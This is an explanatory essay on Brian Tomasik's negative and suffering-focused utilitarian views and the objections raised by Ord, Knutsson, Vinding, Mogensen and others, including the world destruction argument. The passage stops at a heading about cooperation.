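# Criticisms of Brian Tomasik's suffering-focused views and his replies

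## What does Brian Tomasik believe about suffering?

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist who believes that preventing suffering, above all extreme suffering, matters far more than creating happiness. Most of his work is on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, which he started in 2006 as Utilitarian Essays. It covers topics including fisheries, grass lawns, video-game characters and the philosophy of consciousness. In 2013 he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, a think tank that studies how to reduce suffering in the long-run future.

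On his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes his younger self as "a very ordinary utilitarian" in the manner of Peter Singer. At the time, he thought that creating new happy beings was a moral priority. During 2006 he read David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, and met a friend who believed that no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. He came to agree that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of torture. This places him within suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give first priority to reducing suffering. There are many such views, and it takes some work to identify his.

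### Four strengths of negative utilitarianism

In classical utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, where happiness adds to the sum and suffering subtracts from it. In negative utilitarianism, outcomes still determine what is right, but the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering, and happiness has much less weight or none.

Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) traces negative utilitarianism to Karl Popper, who wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. R. N. Smart named the doctrine in a 1958 paper attacking it. Popper replied that he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy.

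Ord thinks the view is a non-starter, but his division of it into four strengths is useful to both sides. Suppose someone who is already free of suffering is offered any number of years of bliss, which they would not miss if it never came. How much suffering would be acceptable in exchange?

| Type | Bliss at no cost | Bliss for a pinprick | Bliss for a day of torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: only suffering counts | Indifferent | Refuse | Refuse |
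| Lexical: happiness counts, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Lexical threshold: beyond some level of suffering, no happiness outweighs it | Accept | Accept, for enough bliss | Refuse |
| Weak: suffering counts for more, at some rate of exchange | Accept | Accept, for enough bliss | Accept, for a great deal of bliss |

Tomasik's name for the weak type is negative-leaning utilitarianism. A classical utilitarian would also accept the torture at some price, only a lower one.

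Ord adds that a classical utilitarian may spend a whole career on suffering for purely practical reasons, which he accepts, because relieving misery often does more good than making happy people happier. Tomasik believes in a deeper asymmetry, which he distinguishes from the practical kind in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, an essay on the website Essays on Reducing Suffering. He grants that in evolved animals the worst pains are stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in one moment, while the best moment gains it little more than a chance at one pregnancy. Artificial minds need not share that history. He also compares the components of pleasure and pain (signals from the senses, learning, memory, planning) and finds that most look the same with the sign flipped. So a mind whose bliss is as intense as the pain of torture seems possible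 to him.

Tomasik would still give priority to preventing torture. He imagines a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the bliss about as intense as the torture. It feels obvious to him that nobody should press it. If nobody does, the blissful minds never exist and so never go without anything, whereas pressing it leaves someone in torment. He guesses that at least half of people would agree, though he has no survey to support this.

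### Three intuitions that cannot all be true

The button case does not tell us which of the four types he holds, since all but the weak type forbid pressing it, and so does a weak type that gives suffering enough weight. In March 2013 Tomasik, in *Am I NLU or NU?*, a post on the utilitarian forum Felicifia, admitted that he could not tell whether he was a negative-leaning utilitarian or a negative utilitarian outright. He reworked the post into *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism*, on Essays on Reducing Suffering, which sets out three claims:

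1. *Happiness can outweigh small pains.* He would put up with mild nausea for extra days with a good friend.
2. *No pain is infinitely worse than any other.* A finite series of pains, each slightly more intense than the last, leads from a mild one to a terrible one, and each step seems to add only a finite amount of badness.
3. *No happiness can outweigh a day in hell.* By hell he means something like drowning in lava while the capacity for pain stays intact all day. He would refuse that for any number of days in heaven.

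These claims conflict if we also accept Tomasik's assumption of linearity, meaning that ten equal experiences are ten times as good or bad as one. Suppose that the day in hell is N times as bad as a bout of nausea. The second claim implies that N is finite, however large. The first implies that some quantity of happiness H outweighs one bout. N × H therefore outweighs N bouts, which are as bad as the day in hell. So a finite quantity of happiness outweighs the day in hell, which contradicts the third claim.

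Linearity was one of the four intuitions in the forum post, and the one he refused to give up. Another way out, taken by the philosopher Larry Temkin, is to deny that "worse than" is transitive, so that A can be worse than B and B worse than C without A being worse than C. In a footnote to an earlier version of the essay, Tomasik (2013) calls this too absurd to consider.

That leaves the three claims, and each type of negative utilitarianism drops one of them. Without the first, happiness cannot outweigh even nausea, let alone hell, and the result is plain negative utilitarianism. Without the second, the series of pains has a break somewhere, and no quantity of milder pain can equal the suffering beyond it, nor can any happiness outweigh it. This is the lexical threshold view. Ordinary numbers cannot express such a ranking, but in the forum thread Tomasik passed on a notation that can: the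 badness of k beings suffering at intensity i is k × ω^i, where ω is larger than every finite number. (In this version every step up in intensity is a threshold.) Without the third claim, enough happiness can outweigh hell, and the result is negative-leaning utilitarianism. The amount needed may be very large. Tomasik's example is millions of years of happy life for one minute inside a brazen bull, a hollow bronze statue in which the victim roasts.

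Tomasik defines the first option, plain negative utilitarianism, as the view that happiness is neutral, which is Ord's absolute type. But someone who thinks happiness is good, though never good enough to outweigh a pain, also rejects the first claim. This is Ord's lexical type, which Tomasik doesn't list separately.

Tomasik ultimately drops none of the claims. Small pains do seem acceptable to him, though he suspects this is partly because he already exists and would feel bad about missing good things. To challenge the idea of a break in the series, he imagines one day of burning at 1000°C, then ten days at 999°C, a hundred at 998°C, and so on down to 10^950 days at 50°C. Each stage seems worse than the one before. But a brain might shift to a different kind of activity somewhere along the way, and that shift might matter. He knows that his feeling about the day in hell is usually attributed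 to scope neglect, the failure of our feelings to keep pace with large numbers. "Maybe so," he writes, but the feeling stays however long he thinks about it.

He also doubts that dropping the first claim would fix the underlying problem, because a similar conflict arises where no happiness is involved. A well-known puzzle compares fifty years of torture for one person with a speck of dust in the eye for each of an unimaginably large number of people. If no pain is infinitely worse than another, enough specks must be worse than the torture. I don't think this counts against plain negative utilitarianism as much as he suggests.

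The third claim compares hell only with happiness, so someone can accept it and still agree that enough dust specks are worse than torture. Tomasik said much the same in the 2013 thread.

The current version of *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism* examines more closely where a threshold could lie. In its thought experiment, a person is offered a large reward for spending a minute in hot water, but can press a button that stops the pain and forfeits the reward. A deterministic simulation of that person could be run at every whole-degree temperature from 40°C to 150°C (Tomasik notes that doing so would be extremely unethical). Each run would show exactly whether the pain was unbearable by this measure. There might not be a single cut-off, since the person might press the button at 55, 57 and 58°C, and then at every temperature above 60°C. The results would also change with a different reward,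 mood or kind of pain. Sharp thresholds can therefore exist, but which of them should matter morally is a choice, and Tomasik concludes that a defender of lexical thresholds would "just have to pick something". Elsewhere he suggests letting the sufferer's own consent determine the threshold, a version he calls consent-based negative utilitarianism.

This doesn't worry Tomasik much, because he thinks all three types recommend roughly the same actions. He says a typical traditional utilitarian would estimate that humanity's future holds perhaps one to ten times as much happiness as suffering, and certainly no more than a thousand times as much. Even as a negative-leaning utilitarian, he would require more than a million times as much, which is more than 1,000 times that upper limit.

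The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends entirely on the figure of a million. A negative-leaning utilitarian who counted suffering five times as heavily as happiness would welcome a future with ten times as much happiness as suffering. The types converge for people who already feel about torture as Tomasik does, but Ord's weak type includes many people who don't.

In 2013 Tomasik wrote that heaven "isn't morally good", merely pleasant for those in it. In *Does Negative Utilitarianism Override Individual Preferences?*, a later essay on the website Essays on Reducing Suffering, he allows that the joys of existing have "a little bit of positive value". He made a similar point in the comments under *Against Negative Utilitarianism* (2021), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He would probably create extra blissful people if it caused literally no harm, but was unsure about doing so if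 it caused even moderate harm to someone else. These remarks rule out the absolute type of negative utilitarianism. He began to have doubts about refusing when offered a googol years (a one followed by a hundred zeros) of superhuman bliss for one minute of torture, and for that reason he gives some credence to a strongly suffering-focused form of the weak view. He would still refuse if he faced the choice himself. He remains undecided among the types that give happiness some value, though in practice he acts much as a strict negative utilitarian would.

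### Value, intensity and consciousness

Tomasik has built his life's work on intuitions that he admits are inconsistent. He can do this because he is a moral anti-realist, meaning he denies that there are facts about value for his intuitions to get wrong. In his essay on symmetry on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he writes that there "is no right answer", only differing intuitions that sometimes conflict. He attributes his own intuitions to evolution, which made bad experiences stronger than good ones, and says he might have cared more about pleasure in a world where five seconds of it could exceed a lifetime's pains. He does not think this undercuts his view, since any other values he might have held would have a similar history.

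Tomasik relied on his moral anti-realism in a 2013 exchange with a forum member who posted as Hedonic Treader. Hedonic Treader argued that because neurons fire at finite rates, pain is finite, and so its badness must be too. Tomasik replied that the firing rates give some support to a finite value but don't require one, because we may assign whatever numbers we want. A moral realist could not answer so easily. But Tomasik's position also means that he cannot tell his opponents they are mistaken, and he accepts this. He says other people find the failure to create vast numbers of happy lives just as horrifying as he finds torture.

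The blogger Bentham's Bulldog objected that what matters is what we would care about if we were fully rational and informed, and that nobody who has not felt superhuman bliss is informed about it. Tomasik conceded that such an experience might change his mind, but he was not sure that the change would be an improvement. His brain would have to be altered for him to have the experience, so he placed it somewhere between learning a new fact and having a surgeon rewire his values. That seems a fair description of the difficulty, though it leaves him relying more on loyalty to his present values than on any argument that they are better.

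He also holds that there is no objective answer to how much happiness or suffering an organism experiences, which is why he had to state his million-to-one ratio in the units of a typical traditional utilitarian. The essay on symmetry gives the example of a computer program that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. If we call 0.5 neutral, a reward of 0.7 is a pleasure that makes up for the pain of a 0.3. If we call 1 neutral, nearly everything that happens to the program is suffering. Nothing in the program settles which is right. He thinks the line between good and bad experience is clearer in complex, humanlike minds, but he does not think this line provides a scale for measuring them. On this view, nobody can appeal to a neutral baseline to show that he overweights suffering or that others neglect it.

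Tomasik takes a similar view of consciousness. *My favorite articles by Brian Tomasik and what they are about*, a reader's guide to his essays, summarises his view that consciousness is a label we apply to physical systems we find similar in certain respects, and that no hidden essence makes the label correct. The word "table" works the same way. Even if we know everything about how a tree stump with a cloth on it is built, we still have to decide whether it counts as a table. Philosophers call this approach eliminativism. It treats flinching, learning to avoid a harm and signalling distress as part of what the word "pain" refers to, not only as evidence of pain. To judge whether something suffers, we pick out its traits and match them to emotions, and people with different theories will match them differently.

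Tomasik believes in graded sentience, the idea that even very simple systems may be able to feel to a small degree, because he thinks a vague term can apply by degrees. In *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism*, he applies the same reasoning to unbearable pain. Since "unbearable" is as vague as "conscious", even a dust speck might count as unbearable in some extremely limited sense, just as anything at all might count as conscious to some tiny degree.

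Vagueness about what counts as suffering may not justify including simple systems. In the discussion under the reader's guide, one participant argued that blurring the line between suffering and other processes should make us more willing to count simple systems, but then granted that it could equally make us more doubtful about the cases we already count. If consciousness is a label, we could also choose not to extend it to simple systems. Tomasik does extend it, and because he also believes that enough small harms can add up to a large one, his choice has consequences for insects, bacteria and computer programs.

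Critics have objected that Tomasik's views override what people want for their own lives, that they would favour destroying the world, and that his claims about wild animals and very simple minds go beyond what the evidence can support.

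## Does his view override what people want for their own lives?

People often accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, and many are glad they did. Such choices may be wrong under a moral theory that gives suffering special weight, even when they harm nobody else. Ord considers this the main argument against negative utilitarianism. He first gives four other arguments, each against one type of negative utilitarianism, from the strictest to the mildest.

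### Muzak, potatoes and a rose thorn

The indifference argument is an objection to the absolute type. Ord imagines a utopia, free of suffering, that is about to lose nearly all its happiness. Its people will have only mild pleasures left, such as muzak and potatoes, an example he borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If only suffering counts, there is no reason to prevent this, since nobody suffers either way.

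The pinprick argument is a similar objection to the lexical type. Someone in the utopia pricks a thumb on a thorn, but the smell of the rose already makes up for it. On this view, we should still reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes if that would prevent the prick.

Magnus Vinding, who defends suffering-focused ethics, thinks Ord's example is persuasive largely because of its wording. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* (2022), he notes that "threat" and "loss" suggest disappointment, although in the example nobody in the poorer world misses anything. He would start with no world at all and ask whether to create blissful beings or perfectly untroubled ones. Choosing the untroubled beings then looks much less callous. But an absolute negative utilitarian who cares only about felt suffering must also be indifferent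 in Ord's original case, where people already exist and want to keep what they have. Vinding points out that a version of negative utilitarianism based on preferences could object to the loss, though that is a different theory from the one Ord attacked.

The indifference argument doesn't apply to Tomasik, who gives happiness a little value, but the pinprick argument is more relevant to his view. In their 2021 exchange, Bentham's Bulldog proposed giving people, just before death, more bliss than all humans have felt so far, in exchange for one pinprick. Tomasik replied that looking forward to such an ending would relieve a great deal of fear, so the example only works if nobody knows about the bliss in advance. Even then, the trade seemed worthwhile to him, probably even if someone else had to bear the pinprick. But he was surer that torture for the sake of bliss is wrong, and if he had to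 give up one intuition, he would give up the one about the pinprick.

### From agony to a pinprick in a hundred steps

A lexical threshold would let him keep both intuitions. Ord's continuity argument, which uses the same kind of series as Tomasik's second claim, is meant to rule out such a threshold. Suppose that 100 small steps lead from agony down to a pinprick, and that each pain is at most twice as bad as the next one down. Agony is then at most 2^100 (about 1.27 × 10^30) times as bad as a pinprick. If one happy year outweighs a pinprick, and happiness adds up without limit, 2^100 happy years outweigh the agony. Any other finite ratio at each step would also give a finite total.

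Ord concludes that a defender of thresholds must accept at least one of three claims: that a barely detectable increase in pain can make it infinitely worse, that one more pinprick can make a collection of pinpricks infinitely worse, or that there is some tiny improvement in the world that no amount of extra happiness could provide. He finds all three unintuitive, though he can imagine someone accepting one if they had to.

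Simon Knutsson (2016), a philosopher who has written several essays on negative utilitarianism, replies that Ord has overlooked some options:

- A defender of thresholds need not call any pain "infinitely worse" than another. It is enough to say that some suffering is worse than any number of milder pains.
- The threshold can be vague. We can distinguish bald people from others without believing that a single hair makes the difference.
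- The value of happiness might have a ceiling. If happiness can never be worth more than 1 million units, it cannot outweigh suffering that is 2 million units bad.

Vinding adds that Ord assumes from the start that we can represent value with ordinary numbers and add them up, which people who hold a lexical view deny.

These replies work better against Ord than against Bentham's Bulldog, who names Tomasik among the defenders of lexical thresholds and whose argument doesn't rely on ratios of badness. Like Tomasik's series of burns at falling temperatures, the argument proceeds in steps, each making the pain slightly milder and much more common. One headache of 100,000 units of pain is as bad as brutal torture, but five of 99,999 units would surely be worse, and 25 of 99,998 units worse still. After 99,900 such steps, 5^99,900 mild headaches of 100 units are worse than the torture. The units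 only mark small differences in pain. The argument depends on each comparison being true and on "worse than" being transitive.

Bentham's Bulldog is too quick to say that every step would hold without a cut-off, and that vagueness therefore cannot help. Someone with a vague threshold can say that some of the comparisons in the middle are neither clearly true nor clearly false, but they still have to give up a comparison that looks obvious on its own. Knutsson's ceiling has a different problem. If a mild headache is one unit bad and headaches add up, no amount of happiness could outweigh 2 million mild headaches either. In any case, Tomasik could not adopt the ceiling without giving up linearity.

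Rejecting the threshold has its own costs, as Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows by deriving a version of it for whole lives. He uses two premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
2. Enough lives that are not worth living, even if only just, can outweigh any number of happy ones.

He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. If one tortured life were no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives, then m tortured lives would be no worse than m × k slightly bad ones, for any m. That contradicts the first premise, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, enough slightly bad lives outweigh any population of happy ones. The single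 tortured life is worse still, so no number of happy lives can outweigh it.

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, and anyone persuaded by the headache example will probably reject his first premise. They must then accept that enough lives just short of being worth living would be worse than ten billion long lives of unbroken agony. Many people find that very hard to believe. The continuity argument makes thresholds seem implausible, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are more plausible.

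### How much is a unit of suffering?

The weak type, to which Tomasik gives some credence, needs no threshold. Ord's incoherence argument is that counting suffering for more may not mean anything. To say that a unit of suffering matters ten times as much as a unit of happiness, we need a common unit, and there is no obvious natural one. Ord can think of two candidates. If a unit measures moral importance, a unit of suffering matters exactly as much as a unit of happiness by definition, and the weak view is just classical utilitarianism. If it measures how much an experience adds to or takes from someone's wellbeing, the weak view makes sense, but following it will mean doing things that are bad for people.

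In *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?*, Knutsson (2016) argues that classical utilitarians have the same problem, because "equal weight" also requires a common unit. Someone might judge that a researcher's joy at the discovery of a lifetime is as great as the misery of a person about to commit suicide. Someone with a weak negative view might answer that only a heroin rush, or a happiness no human has ever felt, could match that misery. Knutsson thinks that people's values already influence such estimates. Both people could claim to weigh happiness and suffering equally while disagreeing about how much of each there is. Tomasik recommends this essay as a more detailed statement of his own position.

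### A trade that everyone wants

Ord's worse-for-everyone argument measures suffering and happiness in units of wellbeing. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. Each person would end up 5 units better off. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the trade scores 10 − 50 = −40, and we would have a duty to prevent it. Any weight above 2 gives this trade a negative score. For smaller weights, we can change the numbers. With a weight of 1.5, accepting 5 units of suffering for 7 of happiness makes everyone 2 units better off but scores 7 − 7.5 = −0.5. The absolute and lexical types rule out all such trades, and the threshold type rules out those in which the suffering passes the threshold.

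He also gives everyday examples, such as going to the gym, working hard to afford nicer food and sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Knutsson doubts that a healthy person suffers at all in these cases. Even if they do, exercise also prevents later health problems, and catching the bus prevents disappointment. Knutsson's own example, which avoids these complications, is someone who lets a medical company make them ill for a short time and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it is reasonable to call that choice unwise.

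Ord's problem remains in the stylised case despite these complaints. Vinding points out that frustrated wants often hurt, so we must stipulate that going without the 10 units would cause less than 5 units of suffering. Vinding and Knutsson therefore offer a more theoretical reply, that suffering might be worse for the sufferer than equally intense happiness is good. The extra weight would then already be part of each person's wellbeing, rather than something morality adds.

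This answers the charge that the theory makes everyone worse off, but the theory still overrides people's judgement about their own wellbeing if they want the trade and it implies that the trade is bad for them. Knutsson replies that every form of utilitarianism does this unless it defines wellbeing by what people want, and that in practice a negative utilitarian would usually let people choose. The forum post *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities* raises the same objection against classical utilitarians, who can favour creating and satisfying new interests over the interests people actually have. That makes it harder for Ord to claim an advantage for his own view, but it doesn't show that overriding people is acceptable.

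### Preferences that conflict

In *Does Negative Utilitarianism Override Individual Preferences?*, on Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik grants that if the universe only ever contained one individual, who preferred X to Y, X would plausibly be better. He then imagines that it contains Alice, who despises her life and wishes she had never been born, and Bob, who is glad to exist. We can have both of them or neither, and either choice goes against what one of them wants or would have wanted. We have no neutral scale for comparing their preferences, so any theory has to rest on a judgement about how to weigh them. A negative utilitarian tends to side with Alice, but Tomasik claims that siding with Bob would be no more respectful of preferences.

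The same conflict can occur within one life. Bob may be glad to exist today, but next year, in unbearable pain, he may wish he didn't. Tomasik treats these as the preferences of two person-moments, Bob today and Bob next year. In consent-based negative utilitarianism, a person-moment who rejects existence or a trade always takes priority.

In one of his two examples, we could create 100 people, 99 of whom would be glad to exist and one of whom would wish not to have existed. On the consent-based view, we shouldn't create them. In the other, someone agrees to a ten-minute ordeal for a later reward. For nine and a half minutes they still think it's a good deal, but in the worst half-minute they are overwhelmed by agony and wish they had never agreed. On the same view, they shouldn't take the deal, however large the reward. If every option involves suffering that someone rejects, the view is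 that we should choose the one with fewer such moments and less intense suffering.

Tomasik thinks Ord's trade of 5 units for 10 is acceptable, and "maybe even net good", if everyone still endorses it while they are suffering. He compares it to one person volunteering to suffer for another. This is a substantial concession, because nobody in Ord's case has conflicting preferences. Tomasik therefore can't defend his view by pointing to the lack of a neutral scale, and he has to change the theory to allow the trade. He admits that he is used to thinking in terms of experiences and cares more about them than about preferences. Ord's argument therefore succeeds against the purely hedonistic form of negative utilitarianism, which counts only how experiences feel.

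On the strict version of the revised theory, a single moment of wishing not to exist makes a whole life net bad. Tomasik thinks most people have at least brief moments like this, because of pain, depression or mere frustration, so this version would count most lives as net bad. He finds it too strict and suggests a weaker version, which he pictures with arrows. Upward arrows stand for moments when someone endorses their existence, and downward arrows for moments when they reject it. Longer arrows mean stronger feelings. Downward arrows count for much more, but enough upward ones can outweigh them.

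Tomasik uses both versions to answer the researcher Carl Shulman, who raised the case of concentration-camp victims who wanted to live and would later have escaped. Shulman argued that killing them would not help them for their own sakes, but would mean "choosing to be their enemy by only selectively attending to their concerns". Tomasik agrees that a victim who was glad to exist throughout should be allowed to exist. But he thinks the charge is unfair if the victim at some point wished never to have been born, because the victim's own wishes then conflict. In his view, a few brief suicidal feelings would not make an otherwise good life bad, but unbearable pain from torture would if it lasted more than a fleeting moment. He imagines the tormented moments asking the happy ones, "How dare you?", and admits that the happy moments could ask the same about being denied existence.

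But Shulman was asking about killing, and Tomasik mostly answers a question about birth. Tomasik notes that if Bob never exists, Bob has no wishes for us to frustrate. That may be a reason to give priority to people like Alice when we decide whom to create, but it doesn't apply to a prisoner who already exists and wants to live. If the strict rule also applied to the prisoner, his future moments of agony would take priority over his wish to live, and Shulman's complaint would stand.

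### Is consent a good place for the threshold?

Ord thought that a threshold below which happiness and suffering count equally would be "particularly odd". Tomasik replies that his own threshold falls where the sufferer stops endorsing their existence, so he does not have to choose an arbitrary level of pain. This is an improvement because it gives a reason for where the threshold falls.

The strict version still has the problem of judging nearly identical lives very differently. Two long, happy lives could be identical except for one minute of terrible pain, which is very slightly worse for the second person. During that minute, the first person is only just glad to exist, while the second would only just prefer not to exist. On the strict version, the first life can be good, but no amount of happiness could make up for the second person's minute. Bentham's Bulldog made this objection to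 consent-based views in the 2021 discussion, in reply to a defence by Vinding. He argued that each person has an exact point at which this change occurs, even if it differs between people.

The weak version closes the gap by giving up the strict priority. If we ignore the reward in the ten-minute ordeal and assume that rejection during the worst half-minute is ten times as strong as endorsement during the rest, the upward arrows add up to 9.5 and the downward arrows to 5. The ordeal is then acceptable if both count equally, but not if downward arrows count double, because they then add up to 10. The idea of consent doesn't determine which weight to use. And whenever the upward arrows win, the weak version allows agony to be imposed on someone at a moment when they are begging for it to stop, for the sake of their happy moments, which is what Tomasik wanted to prevent.

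Bentham's Bulldog also objected that consent depends on someone's willingness to suffer as well as on how much they suffer. The pinpricks of a strict negative utilitarian, who would never accept any pain for any pleasure, would therefore count as worse than other people's. Tomasik, a milder example, writes that he isn't depressed and his life is fine, but that for selfish reasons he would still rather not have existed, because he expects worse suffering at the end of his life. On the strict version, if he thinks this even in a comfortable moment, that moment counts against his whole life.

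Tomasik worries more about the opposite case, in which creatures in endless agony still say they are glad to exist. He suggests that part of their brains would be objecting while other parts overruled it, and that we could side with the part that objects. But he concedes that every brain probably contains parts that are upset at any given moment. If we may discount what a person says because part of their brain disagrees, we could reject Ord's trade after all, and the theory would again override what people want.

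In the reverse of the tortured moment, someone in unimaginable bliss might accept any future torture for one more second of bliss. Vinding notes in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* that the claims people would make in these two states are incompatible, though he thinks we can reasonably doubt that such bliss exists. Such bliss might change Tomasik's own mind, and he thought a few seconds of torture might change many people's minds the other way. Dividing a life into person-moments doesn't settle which moments should take priority. Tomasik's priority for the suffering ones is a further moral judgement, which he accepts is arbitrary in the same way as his critics' judgements.

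### Animals and infants

Consent is harder to apply to beings who cannot think about their lives as a whole. When an adult is in pain and not reflecting on existence, Tomasik suggests imagining that we asked them whether the pain was worth enduring. We can't do this with a baby or a fish. He thinks an adult may feel that a pain is awful but still be glad to exist, while a fish may feel only that the pain is awful. He tentatively counts the fish's reaction as a downward arrow.

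This seems to attribute too much to the fish. Wanting a pain to stop is different from wanting never to have existed. If the fish cannot judge that its life is worth the pain, it presumably cannot judge that it isn't. On the strict version, a baby who cried at a pinprick would also be rejecting its existence, and no later happiness could make up for the pain. The pinprick argument would then apply to beings who cannot endorse their lives, even if consent avoids it for everyone else.

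Tomasik was more cautious about inferring preferences in the other direction. He had defended the deathbed bliss partly because people want their lives to end well, so Bentham's Bulldog limited the example to babies who die before age two. Tomasik agreed that it was "a more tenuous claim" that babies have an implicit preference for future bliss. A baby plainly dislikes a pain it is feeling and may have no idea of a future pleasure, which is some reason to treat the cases differently, but it shows only that the baby wants the pain to end.

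Tomasik points out that if animals rarely endorse their existence while they suffer, the consent-based and hedonistic views will have mostly the same implications for them. He also thinks that animals or simpler minds have most of the sentient experience on Earth. So for most of the beings he cares about, his revised theory leads to much the same conclusions as the hedonistic one that Ord criticised.

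## Would his view call for destroying the world, and why does he urge cooperation?

If a moral theory can override one person's wish to go on living, it may be able to override everyone's. This worry leads to the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism, the world destruction argument. Suppose someone could painlessly end all sentient life. Negative utilitarianism would make this a duty, because nobody would ever suffer again, whereas every other option would leave some suffering. Almost everyone thinks ending all sentient life would be terribly wrong, so critics conclude that the theory is false.

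Philosophers usually trace the argument to R. N. Smart's 1958 reply to Popper. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Knutsson (2017) points out that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already raised it in 1955, against one of his own views. In Ord's version, a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would accept even a violent end to the world, because it would involve little suffering compared with everyday life.

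Popper granted that minimising suffering would call for destroying the world if it were the criterion of right action. But for him it was only one of three rules of thumb for public policy, along with tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Vinding, in his reply to Ord for the Center for Reducing Suffering, thinks this understates Popper's view, since Popper also called the fight against suffering a duty. The argument fails against Popper on either reading, because someone who holds several principles can appeal to one of them when another leads to disaster.

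Tomasik can't answer in the same way, because he uses suffering to judge which outcomes are better overall. He does escape the version of the argument in which the world has become a paradise and only a mild, brief pain remains, because he accepts small pains for the sake of happiness. But he thinks the real world contains far more torture than its happiness could make up for, so his view favours an end to sentient life, other things being equal.

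The anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* describes a version of the theory that counts thwarted preferences instead of suffering. Under this version, killing everyone would be a great evil because people have strong preferences against it. But the FAQ concedes that the theory would still favour extinction if enough people with unsatisfied preferences were going to live in the future.

### Murder and health care

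Ord also argues that if the average human life is bad overall, as many negative utilitarians believe, then it would be good, other things being equal, for people to be murdered. The death of one's mother would be about as good as removing all her suffering and giving her constant bliss for the rest of her life. Her family would grieve, but they would grieve almost as much if she died later, and she would be spared grief of her own. Even if such side effects always made murder wrong, a negative utilitarian would still have to believe it was great for the victim. Similarly, Ord argues, the best health care system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives, and we should copy North Korea's rather than France's.

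Vinding replies that Belgium and the Netherlands would be better models, because they give wide access to pain relief and allow voluntary euthanasia. He also notes that a murder victim may suffer horribly. Classical utilitarians have a similar problem, he adds, because they must say that an early death is better, other things being equal, for anyone whose remaining life would contain more suffering than happiness.

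These replies show that Ord was careless about practical implications, especially in the case of North Korea. But a classical utilitarian has to say that a painless death would in itself be better only for people with miserable futures, while a strict negative utilitarian who counts only experiences has to say this about nearly everyone. On that view, a person's wish to keep living is no reason in itself against a painless death. This objection applies less to Tomasik, because the weaker form of his consent-based view allows a life with a few bad moments to be good.

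### Killing and replacing everyone

Knutsson replies that the argument against negative utilitarianism can also be made against classical utilitarianism, which many people who use the argument prefer. Suppose someone could kill everyone and replace them with new beings who would have slightly more wellbeing in total. Classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the people killed were living in a paradise with no suffering. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described a similar problem in 1984, but Knutsson says philosophers have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite the one against negative utilitarianism.

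In some cases, only the classical utilitarian would have to favour the killing. Suppose the existing population can expect 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, while its replacements would have 1,000 of happiness and 900 of suffering. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 80 to 100, so a classical utilitarian would have to favour the replacement, while a negative utilitarian would have to oppose it because there would be 45 times as much suffering.

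Knutsson finds killing for the sake of extra happiness harder to accept than killing to prevent something worse. Most of us already accept some killing to prevent worse, as when a vet puts down an animal in agony. He also considers the reply that nobody will ever be in a position to replace humanity with happier beings. He thinks someone is about as likely to be in that position as in one where killing everyone would minimise suffering, and that anyone who disagrees needs to explain why.

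Knutsson's argument is a good answer to Ord and other utilitarians who treat world destruction as a reason to prefer their own theory. It doesn't help against someone who thinks killing everyone is wrong in both cases, since that person now has a reason to reject both theories. Knutsson extends the objection to his opponents without resolving it, and he claims only that they are no better off.

The two cases also differ because the replacement would leave a world that contains what classical utilitarians value, while the destruction would leave an empty one. Knutsson responds that no experience rises above neutral, so an empty world lacks nothing of value. Tomasik gives happiness a little value, so he would instead have to say that the loss is real but too small to matter compared with the torture that the destruction would prevent.

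### Would fewer humans mean less suffering?

The world destruction argument assumes that all sentient life would end permanently. The end of humanity alone would be quite different, as Tomasik explains in *Strategic Considerations for Moral Antinatalists*, on Essays on Reducing Suffering. Antinatalists believe it is wrong to have children. Tomasik sympathises with them because some children will have unbearable lives, but he is unsure whether a smaller human population would reduce suffering overall.

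On Tomasik's estimates, voluntary human extinction would probably increase suffering on Earth. A typical American eats at least 25 land animals a year and many more aquatic ones, but Tomasik thinks humans have also reduced the number of wild animals, perhaps by 10% or more, and that those animals would have suffered badly. He estimates that a typical person prevents about 14 million insect-years of suffering every year. If an insect-year includes about ten painful deaths and an American lives for 79 years, one birth in the United States prevents about 11 billion insects from being born.

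The answer changes again if humanity's descendants settle other planets. They might spread wild animals there or run computer simulations of minds that suffer, and a larger population might reach that stage sooner. Tomasik thinks humanity's effect in the long run is likely to be very negative. But he cares less about when settlement happens than about how humane the settlers are, and antinatalists' own children might help make the settlers more humane. He concludes that the net effect of having children is extremely difficult to calculate.

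His figures are guesses, as he says, and the insect estimate matters only if insects matter morally. But the figures make it hard to argue from negative utilitarianism to human extinction. Knutsson notes that even if all sentient life on Earth ended, it could evolve again. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* goes further and says that raising the risk of extinction would be very bad by negative utilitarian standards. It argues that the difference between no future and a decent one is much smaller than the difference between a decent future and a terrible one, so negative utilitarians should join with others to prevent terrible futures.

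This reason for restraint depends on the estimates, so someone who became confident that humanity's future would be terrible could no longer rely on it. Tomasik has other reasons, which concern how to treat people who disagree with us.

### Emacs and Vi

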